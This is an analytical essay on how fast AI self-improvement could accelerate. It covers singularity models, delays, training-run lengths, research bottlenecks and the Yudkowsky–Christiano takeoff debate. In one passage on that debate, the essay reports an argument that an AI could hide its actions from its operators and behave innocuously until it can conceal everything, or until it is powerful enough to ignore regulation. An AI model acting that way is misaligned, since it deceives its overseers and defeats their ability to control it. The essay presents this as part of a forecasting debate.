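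Suppose every round takes one month and squares the capability, which runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The first round contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the doubling time falls from a month to half a month, then a quarter, then an eighth. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time stays at one month and capability stays finite. A forecaster who counted only one doubling of each length would add 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … and wrongly predict a singularity after two months, because that sum omits one of the two half-month doublings, three of the four quarter-month doublings, and so on.

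Accelerating growth is thus weak evidence of a coming singularity. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and its growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would remain finite at every date.

An older example, which Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, does lead to a singularity, because its rounds really do get shorter. Computers have doubled in speed at fairly regular intervals, a trend related to Moore's law. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind this trend, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on:

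2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each round here is exactly one doubling, so generation time and doubling time are the same, and both shrink to zero. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each round for the total time to be finite. For example, if round n takes 2/n² years, the total is about 3.3 years, but if it takes 2/n years, the total is infinite.

In Solomonoff's example, a singularity would require the eleventh doubling to take 17 hours, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips. Software may allow much shorter rounds. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a version in which AI keeps speeding up the training of its successors, though they do not claim that this could continue for ever.

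### Improvements that arrive at random

Research produces improvements at unpredictable times. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies capability by some factor. The average wait gets shorter as the AI becomes more capable. They found that, whatever the size of the improvements, growth in this model is certain to become infinite under the same condition as in the continuous model, which is that λ is greater than β.

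This is consistent with the result that steps prevent a singularity, because the model assumes that the waits between improvements can shrink to nothing. It therefore meets both of Ord's conditions. With the values Li and colleagues use, if each improvement doubles capability, the average waits are 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, each about 0.76 times the one before. The infinite series of waits adds up to 19 months.

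The size of the steps affects how predictable the singularity is and how early people could see it coming. The table compares four sizes of improvement, all with the same initial rate of progress. The continuous model with that rate becomes infinite after 16.65 months.

| Effect of each improvement | Average date of singularity | Middle 90% of dates | Average date when acceleration is detectable | Average time left |
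|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Random delays largely cancel out over many small improvements, so the process behaves almost like the continuous curve, but with a few large improvements, the date of the singularity depends mostly on how soon the first two or three arrive. The chance of a singularity within a year is 14 percent when each improvement doubles capability, compared with 0.7 percent when each adds 10 percent.

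The detection column gives the time an observer would need to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. Although an observer needs 130 improvements of 1 percent and only nine doublings, the 130 small improvements arrive much sooner. This somewhat supports the view that gradual progress gives overseers more warning. But the test favours the observer, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be.

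The dates deserve little weight, and Li and colleagues present them as illustrations. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Economists more often assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same β, the model would have no singularity. One estimate gives a 90 percent range for λ/β of 0.73 to 2.09, so the evidence does not establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

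### Overlapping loops and delays

Real AI development contains many loops at once. Cursor can deploy a new checkpoint every few hours while a much longer project prepares a new base model, and other companies run loops of their own. Improvements from these loops arrive at different times, so the overall curve might be nearly smooth even though every loop works in steps. The next question is whether the overlap also restores the singularity.

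Suppose twelve teams each spend a year improving an AI, starting a month apart. Once all are under way, one finishes every month. With a thousand teams evenly spaced over the year, an improvement would arrive roughly every nine hours. But if each team relies on the AI that was available when it started, every improvement is still made with year-old AI. Adding teams makes improvements more frequent, but each one still takes a year to contribute to another.

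A *delay differential equation* describes the limit of very many such teams:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

The rate of progress at any time depends on the capability T units of time earlier. The table compares this model with the previous models for f(A) = A² and T = 1, assuming capability was 1 until the start.

| Model | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no delay | infinite | – | – | – | – |
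| Rounds of length 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |
| Continuous, delay of 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 78 | about 1,600 |

The delayed curve has no jumps, but it rises more slowly than the staircase. In the staircase, all the work in a round benefits from the improvement just before it, whereas in the delayed model, an improvement made halfway through one unit of time has no effect until halfway through the next.

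A fixed delay always prevents a singularity in this equation. Progress between times 3 and 4, for example, depends only on capability between times 2 and 3. If that capability is finite, so are the rate of progress and the capability at time 4. The same argument applies to every later interval, and it holds for any finite number of teams. Ord notes that a singularity becomes possible if the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough.

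Teams can adopt better AI partway through a project, which makes the average delay shorter than the project. Some delay remains because someone still has to finish the better AI, test it and put it to use.

Li and colleagues reached the same result in a more realistic model, where research labour depends on the AI deployed some time ago and the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current knowledge. Any fixed deployment delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the values above, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means that capability squares itself in that time. An AI 100 times as capable as at the start would be 10,000 times as capable about six months later, and 100 million times as capable after another six.

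Their proof does not cover systems that also have an immediate feedback channel. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold nearly has one, because its edits can take effect within seconds. Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same. In the experiments where agents edited their own code, gains levelled off while the underlying model was fixed, which is consistent with his expectation.

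A related model in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why extra resources can't fully compensate for a delay. It defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = feedback gain / rate at which research gets harder

A small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1. More computers or researchers speed up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty, so in the simplest version of the model they do not change R. They make the amplification faster, but its rate cannot exceed (ln R)/T, where T is the delay. At that limit, the extra improvement is multiplied by R once per delay. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, for example, it could grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however large the research budget.

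Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the delayed model of Li and colleagues is a special case of Burtsev's model, with feedback gain λ and difficulty rising at rate β, so R is λ/β. This is why the two papers give the same formula for the fastest possible growth. Their agreement shows that the mathematics is consistent, but it is not independent evidence about real AI research.

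Overlapping loops can sustain growth that no single loop could. Suppose that each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.6 at a rival that learns from it, and that the rival's improvements do the same in return. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.6, so its feedback fades, but together they produce 1.2 new improvements for each old one, so the feedback grows. Burtsev proves the general result for a version of the model without delays. A regulator who examined each company separately could conclude that none had a self-sustaining loop, although the industry as a whole did.

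Many overlapping loops therefore look continuous, but they do not behave like the continuous model in which improvements take effect at once. The singularity would return only if the time taken to complete a loop shrank towards zero.

### When growth has to stop anyway

Every real process has limits, so it may not matter that a model would become infinite if it continued for ever. Capability could level off because of the laws of physics, the type of chip, a lack of training data or some weakness of the first system. The generation time probably has a minimum as well. Li and colleagues point out that even their model without a delay has no singularity if the rate of improvement eventually stops rising.

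The process then never gets near infinity, so the label "singular" is no longer literally true. But the length of the rounds still affects when capability reaches a given level. In the examples with f(A) = A², suppose growth stops at a million times the starting level. The continuous model reaches that level just before time 1. The model with rounds of length 0.1 reaches it at time 1.6, the model with rounds of length 1 at time 5, and the continuous model with a delay of 1 between times 6 and 7. If one unit of time is a year, people have about one year to prepare in the first case and more than six in the last.

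A short minimum generation time has a smaller effect. In Solomonoff's example, computers become a million times as fast in just under 48 months. If each doubling took at least a month, the first five would take 46.5 months and the remaining fifteen a month each, or 61.5 months in total. This removes the singularity but gives someone preparing for the million-fold increase only about 13.5 more months.

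Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases because of such limits. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided each round still raised capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability would level off near its ceiling. A singular model might fit the second phase well and then fail, with most of the growth still to come.

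Amplification can also end gradually, as research gets harder. In Burtsev's model, difficulty rises more steeply as capability nears the limit of what the current methods can achieve. In his reference case, the rate is 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to that limit. If the feedback gain stayed at 4, R would be 2(1 − x). It would start at 2 and fall to 1 at the halfway point, after which feedback would no longer amplify improvements. Capability could still rise quickly for a time, and a new method could raise the limit and restart amplification.

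Growth without a singularity can still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up further. The curve of progress would have the same shape as with human researchers, but a decade of progress would happen every year, so society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.

In these models, measurements over a few rounds can neither prove nor exclude singular growth, because it depends on the whole future course of the generation times and gains. Strong returns over some range are evidence for it, but later rounds might be slower, or might stop getting shorter. Whether growth is singular also depends on small differences in quantities that people measure badly. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement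 learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

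## How long one round of improvement takes

Ord proposes that developers report their generation times, which would show how long a round of improvement now takes. A round lasts from when an AI starts helping with research until a better AI, partly the result of that help, takes over the work. During that time, someone has to think of an improvement, try it out, train the new system, test it and put it to use. Burtsev counts all of this, including the evaluation of the successor, as the delay in his model.

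### From scaffolds to chip-making machines

AI can improve AI through several loops at once, and these loops differ in length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives lengths of seconds for designing a better scaffold, months for improving pretraining, and decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

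| What changes | Time for one round | What it can improve | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds to write, often hours to test | Tools, instructions, memory, number of attempts | The model's own reasoning |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Hours for an update like Composer's, longer for a large run | Reliability, habits, particular skills | The network's layout and most of its knowledge |
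| Weights, through a new pretraining run | Months | Knowledge and general ability | The chips |
| Chip design | Months or years | Computation per chip | The manufacturing process |
| Chip-making equipment | Up to decades | What any chip design can achieve | The algorithms |

A 90-day training run is long enough for 432 of Cursor's five-hour cycles. But the shortest loops probably run out of improvements first, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

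A longer loop can make further improvements possible in the shorter ones. A new model can reliably use tools that the old one could not, and a new chip allows a larger training run. Progress over several years therefore depends heavily on the slow loops. Some of their delays have little to do with intelligence. Even if an AI could design a chip in an afternoon, a factory would still have to make it and a data centre would have to install it.

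### Training runs and the gaps between releases

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, based on 38 models released since 2020. For notable AI models of all kinds, it estimates a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

This cannot continue for long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the developer must finish by a fixed date. A run of length T collects computation in proportion to T, but it relies on the technology available at its start, which is worse by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is the rate of technical progress. The product, Te^(−gT), is largest when

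T = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the money. The combined growth rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, so the longest worthwhile training run, 1/g, is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

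The formula also suggests that faster research would shorten the runs. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the longest worthwhile run would be about six weeks.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson estimated that a leading training run takes about three months and that frontier releases come one to two years apart. Since then, the gaps between OpenAI's releases have ranged from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on which releases one compares.

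These gaps between releases do not directly measure how long a generation takes. A developer with several projects under way can release a model every two months even if each model takes a year to develop. A company can also use a model in its own research before releasing it to customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, lists internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

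### Whether retraining slows an acceleration

In a note he describes as rough, Davidson considers what would happen once AI had taken over all AI research. He concludes that if better algorithms helped only after a long new training run, the wait would slow the acceleration of progress but not prevent it.

Davidson's theoretical argument starts with the number of times software must double in efficiency before the pace of software progress doubles. A low number means rapid acceleration. His central estimate is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

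Retraining adds a step to each round, so to double the overall pace, developers must now halve the training time as well as the research time. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time if developers use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a more capable one with the same amount. The number of software doublings needed to double the pace therefore rises from N to N + 1.

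The continuous model of growth shows how much this matters. If S is software efficiency, starting at 1, and its growth rate doubles with every N doublings of S, then

dS/dt = g₀S^(1 + 1/N)

where g₀ is the initial growth rate. S reaches infinity at time N/g₀. Raising N from five to six makes this 20 percent longer, which matches Davidson's estimate. If N were only one, retraining would raise it to two and double the time, so the most extreme scenarios lose the most speed.

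The argument depends on developers being able to spread training over enough chips to finish sooner. If they cannot, retraining could cause a much longer delay. It also treats research and training as separate steps, although in practice a company can look for better algorithms while its next model trains.

Davidson's toy model gives a much longer delay. In it, an AI that can do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP. If the amount of AI labour stayed fixed, software efficiency would double in about a month, roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. In the version without retraining, all the computation goes into research and every discovery takes effect at once, while the version with retraining splits the computation equally between research and continuous training.

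That training makes little difference at first, because the original run had already lasted 100 days. After 60 days, the total effective training is only 1.6 times that of the original run. It reaches 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200, according to the note's table, though the note's text gives higher figures. The next table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

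| Software doublings per doubling of pace | No retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also assumes faster initial research, with software doubling in half a month. Davidson concludes from these results that if the first fully automated research system takes three months to train, the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless improvements that need no retraining speed it up.

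For N = 3, the theoretical argument would lengthen five months to a little under seven, while the toy model lengthens them to 10 or 16. Davidson attributes the difference to the length of training runs when the calculation begins. In his theory, AI takes over research gradually and developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. The toy model starts with research suddenly ten times as fast and training runs still at their old length. Retraining would therefore cause more delay if AI took over research abruptly than if it did so gradually.

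With a 30-day first run, the results support this explanation, but retraining still doubles the time. Some of the remaining difference may come from the computation that the toy model moves from research to training.

It is unclear which starting point is more realistic. The trend towards longer runs counts against Davidson's theory, but the six-week limit calculated above gives developers a reason to shorten their runs once research accelerates. The toy model may also underestimate how much training is needed, because its AI keeps the benefit of all earlier training and never starts from scratch. Davidson mentions a version by Ege Erdil in which each model needs a new run, but does not report its results.

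### Improving a model without a new run

Developers can avoid some of this delay with better prompts, better tools, cheaper ways to run a model and perhaps fine-tuning. Davidson left these out of his retraining calculations and says they could allow a very fast takeoff. The evidence on small updates makes that seem less likely for prompts, tools and light fine-tuning, since much of their benefit comes from abilities the model already has.

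Continued training can add more, but Cursor still needed a long run for Composer 2, because starting from Kimi K2.5 saved only about a quarter of the total computation. A developer who continues training an old model must also keep most of its design, so a better network layout may require training a new model from scratch.

Cheaper inference, which means running a finished model at lower cost, lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the resulting AI labour as

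KC^γ

K is the computation used to run the AI researchers, and C is their capability, defined as e raised to their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, using data from 2023 that they consider out of date. With these values, halving the cost of inference adds as much AI labour as switching to a model that scores 2.3 to 4.6 points higher, and it requires no training. But extra copies of a model miss the same things, and each copy needs computation for its experiments.

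### Why faster training code saves less time than it seems

AI has become much better at speeding up training code, which bears directly on training time. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

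A frontier training run is unlikely to become 52 times as fast, because its engineers have already removed much of the waste. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs on the chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 percent efficiency, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

Even a 52-fold speed-up of the final run would have a limited effect on the whole round. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speed-up as

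1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that benefits and s is how much faster that part becomes. Suppose a round takes twelve months, three of them for the final training run. With p = 0.25 and s = 52, the overall speed-up is only 1.3, and the round still takes nine months.

Faster code would help more if it also sped up experiments, many of which are training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. The estimate is of computation, not time, but if training and experiments together took eight of the twelve months, making both 52 times faster would shorten the round to a little over four months. People and AI systems would spend nearly all of that time choosing experiments, interpreting results and testing the new model.

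A developer might also use faster code to train a larger model in the same three months. The round would take just as long but produce a bigger improvement.

### Testing, pauses and the shortest possible round

Ord expects that AI could shorten each loop by a large factor, but that some minimum time would remain for each. Testing is a likely reason, especially if testers need to watch a system in use for weeks. Suppose research and training at first take nine months and testing takes three. If each round doubles capability and halves the time for the next round's research and training, but testing cannot go any faster, the rounds develop like this:

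| Round | Research and training | Testing | Total | Growth per year at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 3 months | 7.5 months | 3 times |
| 3 | 2.3 months | 3 months | 5.3 months | 4.9 times |
| 4 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 4.1 months | 7.5 times |
| 5 | 0.6 months | 3 months | 3.6 months | 10.3 times |
| Later rounds | Almost none | 3 months | Almost 3 months | Almost 16 times |

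The rounds get shorter until testing takes up nearly all of the time. Growth then changes from faster than exponential to exponential at a much higher rate, as Ord expects. If each round added a fixed amount to capability instead of doubling it, the later growth would be linear.

Pauses lengthen a round in the same way. Ord mentions compulsory pauses at particular levels of capability as one possible restriction on self-improvement. A one-month pause adds about 8 percent to a twelve-month round but a third to a three-month round, so the same pause slows a fast loop proportionally more. A pause does not limit how much a model improves within the round. For that, Ord mentions a limit on how much capability can increase per month.

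Tests and pauses lengthen a round of improvement only if they delay the AI's use in research. If a company's researchers start using a new model while outside experts are still testing it, the tests delay its release but not the next round of improvement. A rule meant to slow self-improvement would therefore have to cover internal use.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Short rounds make an acceleration faster, but they do not cause one if each improvement leads to less and less further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues set out a test for this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Their condition is

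(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They assume both triple each year, which gives a value of 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training computation.

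The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase at 9 percent. They note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded.

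The true figure could well be lower. The fourfold gain is the median of 130 employees' guesses about their own output with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks it is somewhat too high. Research also depends on computation for experiments, not just human work.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all of the gain had come in the last nine points, the effect over those nine would be at the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the current effect. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is too rough to show whether AI research is above or below it.

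Their formula for AI labour offers another way to estimate the missing factor, which equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share would have to be about half for the loop to sustain itself. If γ is 0.15, even spending the entire budget this way would fall slightly short. There are no public data on the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computation used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That fraction must therefore have been below 1 percent at the start, and it could now be substantial.

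An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's computation to almost zero halves the total, after which further work on it saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think growth spurts are more likely in work that computers can easily check, such as making code faster, than in work that needs judgement about which ideas matter.

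Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. In that case, capability would eventually stop rising until developers had more chips. Revenue from AI can help pay for those chips, but this feedback loop is slower and has its own obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

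Two of the economists write in a separate note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he expects that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because each round loses some of its potential gain to friction. He still accepts that AI has become central to making better AI, expects a huge step in 2026, and thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers.

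One obstacle is that automated research works best with a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. A better score also doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Lambert argues that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about automated design of AI models during his doctorate, but it never changed how he worked.

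Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work productively on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law as well. If agents can share 90 percent of the work, ten agents speed up the whole job 5.3 times and a hundred speed it up 9.2 times, but even 10,000 cannot speed it up ten times.

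His remaining objection is about money and politics inside companies. People decide which projects get computation worth billions of dollars, and he doubts they will hand all of it to AI systems.

A reader of Interconnects raised the most important question about Lambert's use of Amdahl's law, which is whether the friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. Although adding agents soon stops helping, improving them might continue to help. If AI learned to do most of the work that now depends on a few people, the share of the work that agents can divide among themselves might rise from 90 to 99 percent, which would raise the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold.

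Anthropic answers a similar objection by arguing that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It also gives some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked several models what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's in 51 percent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. The test favours the models because it includes only moments when the human's choice could have been better.

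Another Anthropic experiment offers evidence for both sides. Over about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of a performance gap on a problem about using weak models to supervise stronger ones. A team of AI agents closed 97 percent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which is the kind of loss Lambert describes.

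Losses do not rule out acceleration, however. Burtsev includes them in his reproduction number, which in full is

R = χa/σ

Here a is the potential feedback from a better AI, χ is the fraction that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a is 2 and σ is 1, a loop that loses 40 percent of its potential gain has an R of 1.2, so improvements amplify. If it loses 60 percent, R is 0.8 and they fade. Lambert gives good reasons to think χ is below 1, but to support his argument he would need to estimate how far below.

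His forecast of linear progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if every five points on Epoch's index of general capability correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, linear growth on the index would mean exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete.

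Even with an agreed scale, the first few rounds might not settle the dispute. In Burtsev's model, if R is 1.1, the delay is six months and research gets harder at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, a small extra improvement grows by less than 7 percent a year. Ordinary variation between models could easily hide an effect that small.

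## Whether capability has risen smoothly or in jumps

A few rounds of improvement may be too noisy to show whether AI is accelerating its own development, but we now have several years of AI test results and centuries of data on other technologies. Both are relevant to a debate that predates today's language models. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, much as a long series of inventions had produced the Industrial Revolution. Christiano later defended the gradualist view, and he and Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2021.

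### Whether precursors matter

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine usually comes first because it is easier to build. He also argues that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would still be extremely useful, so companies would build and use it. He therefore predicts that the world economy will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Even the takeoff Christiano calls slow would include growth of about 19 percent a year during those four years, and he gives a faster takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance.

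He expects self-improvement to follow the same pattern, with AI that is mediocre at improving AI arriving before AI that is great at it. A tool that helps programmers write code slightly faster already speeds up AI research a little. In this view, the loop is already running, with no distinct starting point, and it speeds up as tools improve.

In *Comments on “Takeoff Speeds”* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that precursors usually exist but argues that they don't have to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but that had little practical use. No cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Whatever happens with AI, he says, people will be able to find some quantity that rose smoothly, but it may not be the one that affected the world. Astral Codex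 Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 in one year results in a minor research paper, but going from 66 to about 200 in a later year transforms society.

Yudkowsky also argues that a small gain in ability can completely change an AI's behavior. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, but it would be free to act once it could hide all of them. Regulation could similarly cause a sudden change in the economic record, by keeping moderately capable AI out of use until a system is powerful enough to ignore the rules.

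Yudkowsky's main historical example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are built in much the same way, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it could leave simple improvements untried for a very long time. He expects AI companies to find such improvements early because they want useful systems. Yudkowsky replies that humans still prove that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

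The evidence on small weight updates suggests that companies leave some easy gains unused. The s1 experiment needed only 1,000 examples to bring out a reasoning ability that was mostly present already. Judging how large a jump such gains can cause requires looking at how capability has risen so far.

### What happens near a threshold

On self-improvement, Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops do not respond smoothly to small changes. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. A reaction with *k* = 0.999 dies out, and one with *k* = 1.001 keeps growing. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the numbers are:

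| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | almost none | about 22 million |

The eventual difference is enormous, as Yudkowsky says, but it takes many generations to appear. In a reactor, generations last a small fraction of a second. If an AI generation lasted a month, 100 generations would take more than eight years, and an observer would see little change as *k* passed 1. A sudden takeoff would require very short generations, or a *k* that quickly rose far above 1.

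Astral Codex Ten found the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction confusing, arguing that AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold. Burtsev's model does include an equivalent, because research can get harder and cancel out the gains from a better AI.

Even without a threshold, the intermediate stages may be short. Suppose each breakthrough takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does its share almost instantly. If the human share falls by one hour a month, research is twice as fast after 50 months, ten times as fast after 90 and a hundred times as fast after 99. Research still passes through every intermediate level, as Christiano expects, but the last tenfold gain takes only nine months. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month or even an hour. Much of the dispute is therefore about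 how long the intermediate stages last.

### Why the two sides rarely persuade each other

Jan Kulveit suggests in *Continuity Assumptions* that whether people expect smooth progress or jumps depends more on a lifetime of doing mathematics and science than on particular facts about AI. A single new result therefore does little to change their expectations, and clever people can usually interpret it to fit what they already believed. Someone who expects a jump in one quantity, such as how general an AI's reasoning is, also tends to expect jumps in others, such as its ability to deceive.

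GPT-3, for example, prompted disagreement about whether progress had been smooth. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the model's perplexity on a standard set of texts mostly continued the earlier trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted its new abilities from that trend, a point similar to one in the dispute over emergent abilities. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen. Christiano asked for a different measure, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and offered to predict gradual progress on that.

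Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction to disagree about, because both expected steady growth until the moment when Yudkowsky expects disaster. They settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain date, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Their odds were so close that neither result would be much evidence for either view. After the debate, users of the forecasting site Metaculus lowered their probability of Christiano's four-year doubling by about 4 percent, to 69 percent.

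### Jumps in older technologies

One way to make the question less dependent on intuition is to count jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

years ahead = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years *moderate* and a jump of more than 100 years *large*. It calls a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

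The researchers examined 38 trends. They found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them, and large, robust jumps in 12. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps, including these:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
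| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even in these trends, large and robust jumps supplied only 14 percent of the progress on average. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check, found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies, of which about four, at a guess, would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. Neither of the AI trends in the AI Impacts survey contained a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

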